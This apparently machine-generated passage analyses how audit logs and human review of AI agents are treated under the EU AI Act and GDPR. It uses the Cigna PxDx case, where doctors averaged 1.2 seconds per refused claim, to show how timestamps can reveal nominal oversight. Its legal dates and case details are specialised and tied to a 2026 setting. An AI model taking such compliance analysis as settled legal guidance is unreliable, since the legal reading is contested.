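A customer usually gets a short version of the timeline and cannot check it against the logs. A neat list of completed steps could therefore make the customer confident without good reason. The company should say which steps someone has independently verified and which rest on the agent's report. It should also list what the agent assumed or failed to find, because participants in the trace studies found this information helpful and an ordinary list of actions leaves it out.

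A manager who wants to know whether an employee was careless can reduce hindsight bias by reading the timeline in stages. At each decision, the manager would see only what the employee could see then, and would write down a judgement before reading on. Giving the first part to a colleague who doesn't know how the case ended would help even more. If the firm uses timelines to check agents' work, it should test the display on runs with known errors and count how many the reviewers find, rather than only asking reviewers whether they feel confident.

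In court, each side has a reason to select the entries that help its case. A patient's lawyer would show the AI flag, while the radiologist's lawyer would add the false-alarm rate and the first reading. The radiologist's lawyer can do so only if the hospital recorded the readings separately and kept the error rates for the version of the AI in use that day. Parties should also be able to see the original records behind a timeline, since even small changes, such as a missing error rate or a shortened instruction, can affect whom people blame.

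## European logging duties and proof of real review

In the radiology cases, the defence depended on records that the hospital happened to keep. The European Union's AI Act will make logs compulsory for some AI systems and require that people can oversee those systems. A firm could meet both duties and still have no evidence that anyone examined a particular decision.

### Five duties and their dates

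Most of these duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

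| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Applies to Annex III systems from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
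| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain individual decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

The first four duties were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by sixteen months, and the duties for systems in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Its preamble gives the reasons: technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs.

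A provider that has lawfully supplied one unit of a system before the new date can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this exemption will apply to agents, whose providers may replace the underlying model several times a year. A new model could change an agent's behaviour a great deal while the screens and tools stay the same.

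Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt its operation. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in compliance, checks the first three abilities separately, including whether people can use each one in time. An employee can easily disregard an agent's recommendation to reject a job applicant, but may have no way to reverse a rejection that the agent has already emailed.

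*Agentic process evidence* (2026) distinguishes the duty to keep logs from the duty to make oversight possible. Janssen adds that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 but be useless as evidence under Article 14 if it doesn't show how an alert, a reviewer and a decision were connected. Even a well-structured log would only help to prove oversight, and the provider would still have to give reviewers a working way to intervene.

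### The named reviewer in Article 12

Article 12 contains two standards of record-keeping. The general one applies to every high-risk system and describes what the logs are for. The stricter one applies to certain systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a police database. This table follows the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*:

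| What the logs must cover | All high-risk systems | Certain remote biometric systems |
|---|---|---|
| Events relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications | Yes | Yes |
| Events relevant to monitoring by the provider and deployer | Yes | Yes |
| Start and end of each use | Not named | Yes |
| Database that the system searched | Not named | Yes |
| Input that produced a match | Not named | Yes |
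| People who verified the result | Not named | Yes |

The last row follows from a special rule in Article 14 that at least two competent people must normally verify a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. The log lets an authority check who they were. The Act has no general rule requiring two people to check each result from a credit or hiring system, and Article 12 does not require the log to identify anyone who checked one.

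Even the strict list, which requires the identity of the people who verified a match, does not require a record of what each of them saw, how long they looked or whether they disagreed at first.

Compliance software can make the general duty look more specific than it is. *ComplianceAtlas* flags a log as deficient if it lacks "mandatory fields" such as the operator's identity and the system's output. These fields are sensible, but Article 12 does not list them for high-risk systems in general. An auditor using the tool might therefore report a weak record as a breach of the law.

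*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging partly to comply with Article 12. Its system traced calls to the language model but recorded use by customer organisation, not by individual. The paper treats the missing identity of the reviewer as a remaining gap, but notes that the clause requiring it covers only certain systems. Most companies with the same gap will not be breaking Article 12, but in a dispute they will be unable to show which employee checked the output.

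Researchers disagree about how much the general duty already implies. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes recording each transfer of authority, each oversight checkpoint and who owned the final decision. On Mahale's narrower reading of the Act, Article 12's purposes concern the risks and performance of the whole system, so a provider could meet them without being able to identify which step decided a contested case.

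Mahale's reading is closer to the text. The broader reading makes sense for a product whose safety depends on a human check, because its provider can hardly monitor the risks without knowing whether reviewers ever reject anything. But totals could be enough for that, and a total of 40 rejections in 10,000 cases would not show what happened to any one applicant.

### Whether a general-purpose agent is covered

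An agent's intended purpose matters most in deciding whether it is high-risk. Being powerful or acting alone is not enough to make it so. Paying suppliers is not an Annex III use, so Articles 12 and 14 probably would not cover the agent in the invoice example, although its mistake cost €24,000. They would probably cover an agent sold for screening job applicants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a system in a listed area is not automatically high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some that pose no significant risk.

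General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers advertise them for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such a system as high-risk if its documents and marketing present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider whose advertisements showed the agent ranking CVs would not avoid this classification by forbidding its use for recruitment in the terms of service.

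On this reading, many general-purpose agents could already be high-risk unless their providers clearly restrict how they are used. The high-risk rules would then also cover many harmless uses, since the same agent might screen applicants for one customer and book meeting rooms for another. Providers therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses in all their materials, which would leave customers to work out whether their own uses are high-risk.

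A customer can become a provider by changing what an agent is for. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. The organisation would have the provider's duties, including logging, although another company built the agent and decided which permission events it records. The original provider must normally share documents and technical access with the new one, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A customer could therefore have the duty to log without the access needed to do it well.

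According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines require human oversight of high-risk systems, and adding a human approver does not take a system out of that class. Linked agents are also assessed together under the guidelines if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a firm couldn't avoid the duties by having one agent score applicants and another send the rejections.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes, but only to describe which systems an outside assessor is qualified to examine. The list sets no separate logging duties for agents.

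The regulation also gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose provider built the underlying model, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. The Office can order such a company to preserve data, and its inspectors can ask staff for explanations and record the answers. Those powers could supply some of what an automatic log leaves out, such as why on-call staff at OpenAI advised against stopping a run. But the Office can use them only to enforce the Act, so it would first need grounds to think that a duty under the Act was involved.

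### Standards and guidance on log content

The law leaves the details missing from Article 12 to a technical standard, but the Commission's request for that standard refers back to the article. Mahale found that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for logging specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12".

The drafters of prEN 18229-1, the draft standard on logging, can still add useful content. The draft was open for formal comments until 20 August 2026. Mahale could not read it and found no reference to a harmonised standard under the Act in the EU's Official Journal. Until the EU publishes one, no company can gain a legal presumption that its logs comply by following a standard.

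A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, deals specifically with logging by AI systems and was still a draft in 2025. Its publication would give companies a common format, but would not by itself create that presumption under European law, because the presumption depends on the reference in the Official Journal.

The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, so they do not address whether a log should identify a reviewer. They are not binding, and the consultation on them closed on 23 June 2026. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which include logging and oversight. Those would be the natural place to address the question.

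Voluntary rules are already more specific. The security organisation OWASP has a verification standard for AI, quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, that includes a logging rule for security-critical actions an agent takes on its own initiative. For each such action, audit logs should record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. A company could adopt that rule now, whatever the European drafters decide.

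### An explanation without a required log

Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The right covers most kinds of Annex III system. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Mahale notes that the deployer need not explain how the system produced its output.

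Suppose an AI agent collects a loan applicant's records and recommends a refusal, and the bank then refuses the loan. To describe the agent's role truthfully, the bank needs a record of whether the loan officer assessed the recommendation or simply confirmed it.

According to Mahale, this right has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before anyone must keep the logs that could support an explanation. But a bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet, because the rule that classifies them as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. An applicant could reply that the EU left Article 86 in force and that her bank's system is plainly listed in Annex III. A court would have to decide between them.

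Even after the logging duty begins, the record may have gaps. Providers must keep technical documents for ten years but logs for only six months at minimum. A firm that deletes its logs after six months may lose the entry that created a standing permission still in use. Each company also keeps only the logs it controls, so if an agent uses several outside services, no one company might hold the full record.

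### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

An American insurance dispute shows how timestamps can count against an approval. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described the health insurer Cigna's PxDx system in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The software compared the treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and flagged mismatches for a company doctor, who could sign off refusals in batches.

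Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor had signed off on each refusal, so a record that listed only the approver and the decision would have looked normal.

An average does not show how long any one claim took. A doctor might have passed most of them instantly and studied a few. But the average does limit how many claims could have had a proper look:

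`largest possible share taking at least t seconds = 1.2 / t`

| Time needed for a proper look | Largest possible share of claims |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 4% |
| 2 minutes | 1% |

If opening and reading a patient's file takes two minutes, the doctors could have done it for at most one claim in a hundred, and only by spending no time on the others. This assumes the records captured all the time doctors spent on these claims, so Cigna could weaken the inference by showing that the doctors did some of the work outside the recorded time.

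Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI, that speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. A review after treatment can't prevent that treatment, but a patient whose claim is refused may have to pay the bill.

Cigna's best argument is that some mismatches may need no medical judgement. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the file for five minutes will reach the same result as the software. The timestamps are therefore weak evidence of how many refusals were wrong, but much stronger evidence against the claim that a doctor made an individual medical decision.

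That distinction mattered in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action that patients brought in federal court in California in July 2023. Under their insurance plans, a medical director was to decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025, the judge dismissed parts of the case but let others continue, reasoning that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to make that decision in the doctor's place. Because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked or whether Cigna owed anyone money.

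### What would show a real review

European data protection law already has a test for whether human approval is merely nominal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid this rule by adding a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

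A log can provide evidence for parts of that test. Access rights can show that a loan officer was able to reverse a refusal, and a record of opened documents can show that she had the applicant's payslips on her screen. The time between opening the case and deciding it can show that she had long enough to read them. None of this proves that she thought about the case, since a screen can stay open during a phone call, but a very short interval can show that she did not review it.

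A high approval rate alone doesn't show that an officer is careless. To check, the bank can add a few test cases with known mistakes, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. An officer who catches most of them is much more likely to be reviewing the other cases too. Her notes on an individual case are even stronger evidence that she reviewed it if they mention a fact that was in the file but not in the agent's summary.

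The AI Act doesn't directly require any of these tests. Article 14 concerns whether a system allows effective oversight, and Article 26 concerns whether the deployer has assigned suitable people to carry it out. A bank with a good interface and a well-trained officer might formally satisfy both while giving her 900 cases a day. Records of her workload would show the problem and direct attention to the manager who set the quota.

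### Privacy of the people in the log

A detailed log of reviews can also show when employees took breaks, how fast they read and how often they disagreed with the software. This information is personal data under the GDPR, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also subject to data protection law.

The GDPR allows such logs within limits. An employer needs a legal basis, and may collect only the data its purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary. For the biometric systems covered by Article 12 of the AI Act, the duty to identify the people who verify results can provide the legal basis. Most other employers would have to show that their interest in accountability outweighs the intrusion on staff. Employees' consent is usually a poor basis, because few feel free to refuse their employer.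 National employment law may add limits or require talks with worker representatives.

Those rules favour recording the review rather than monitoring the person doing it. A bank can show that an officer had a file open for three minutes by logging when she opened and closed it, without recording her keystrokes or webcam or taking continuous screenshots. It should also keep review times out of performance rankings. Otherwise, officers may work too fast to meet a target or leave files open to look careful, and either would make the times worthless as evidence.

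The bank can keep a detailed log and still limit who sees it. It could replace names with codes and let a separate team hold the key, to use only after a complaint or a suspected error. The officer should be able to see her own entries. They may be her best defence if someone accuses her of carelessness, because they could show how many cases she had that day and what the summary left out.

A customer's right to see their personal data does not automatically include the names of employees who looked at it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request from a man, both a customer and an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who wanted to know who had looked at his data. He was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches. He could have the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. A rejected applicant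 might similarly find out when someone opened her file but not who it was.

These limits are harder to apply when several companies share an agent's work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that such companies have no common way to combine their evidence. If each keeps a full copy of the reviewer's name and times, the reviewer's data spread widely and somebody has to delete every copy. The companies could instead share a case number and leave the name with the reviewer's employer.

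The employer can set a different retention period for each kind of entry. It might remove names from routine approvals after the legal minimum, keep anonymous totals to monitor the system, and hold the full record of a disputed case until the dispute ends. The GDPR allows an employer to refuse erasure where it needs the data for legal claims, but a remote chance of a lawsuit would not justify keeping every reviewer's timings forever.
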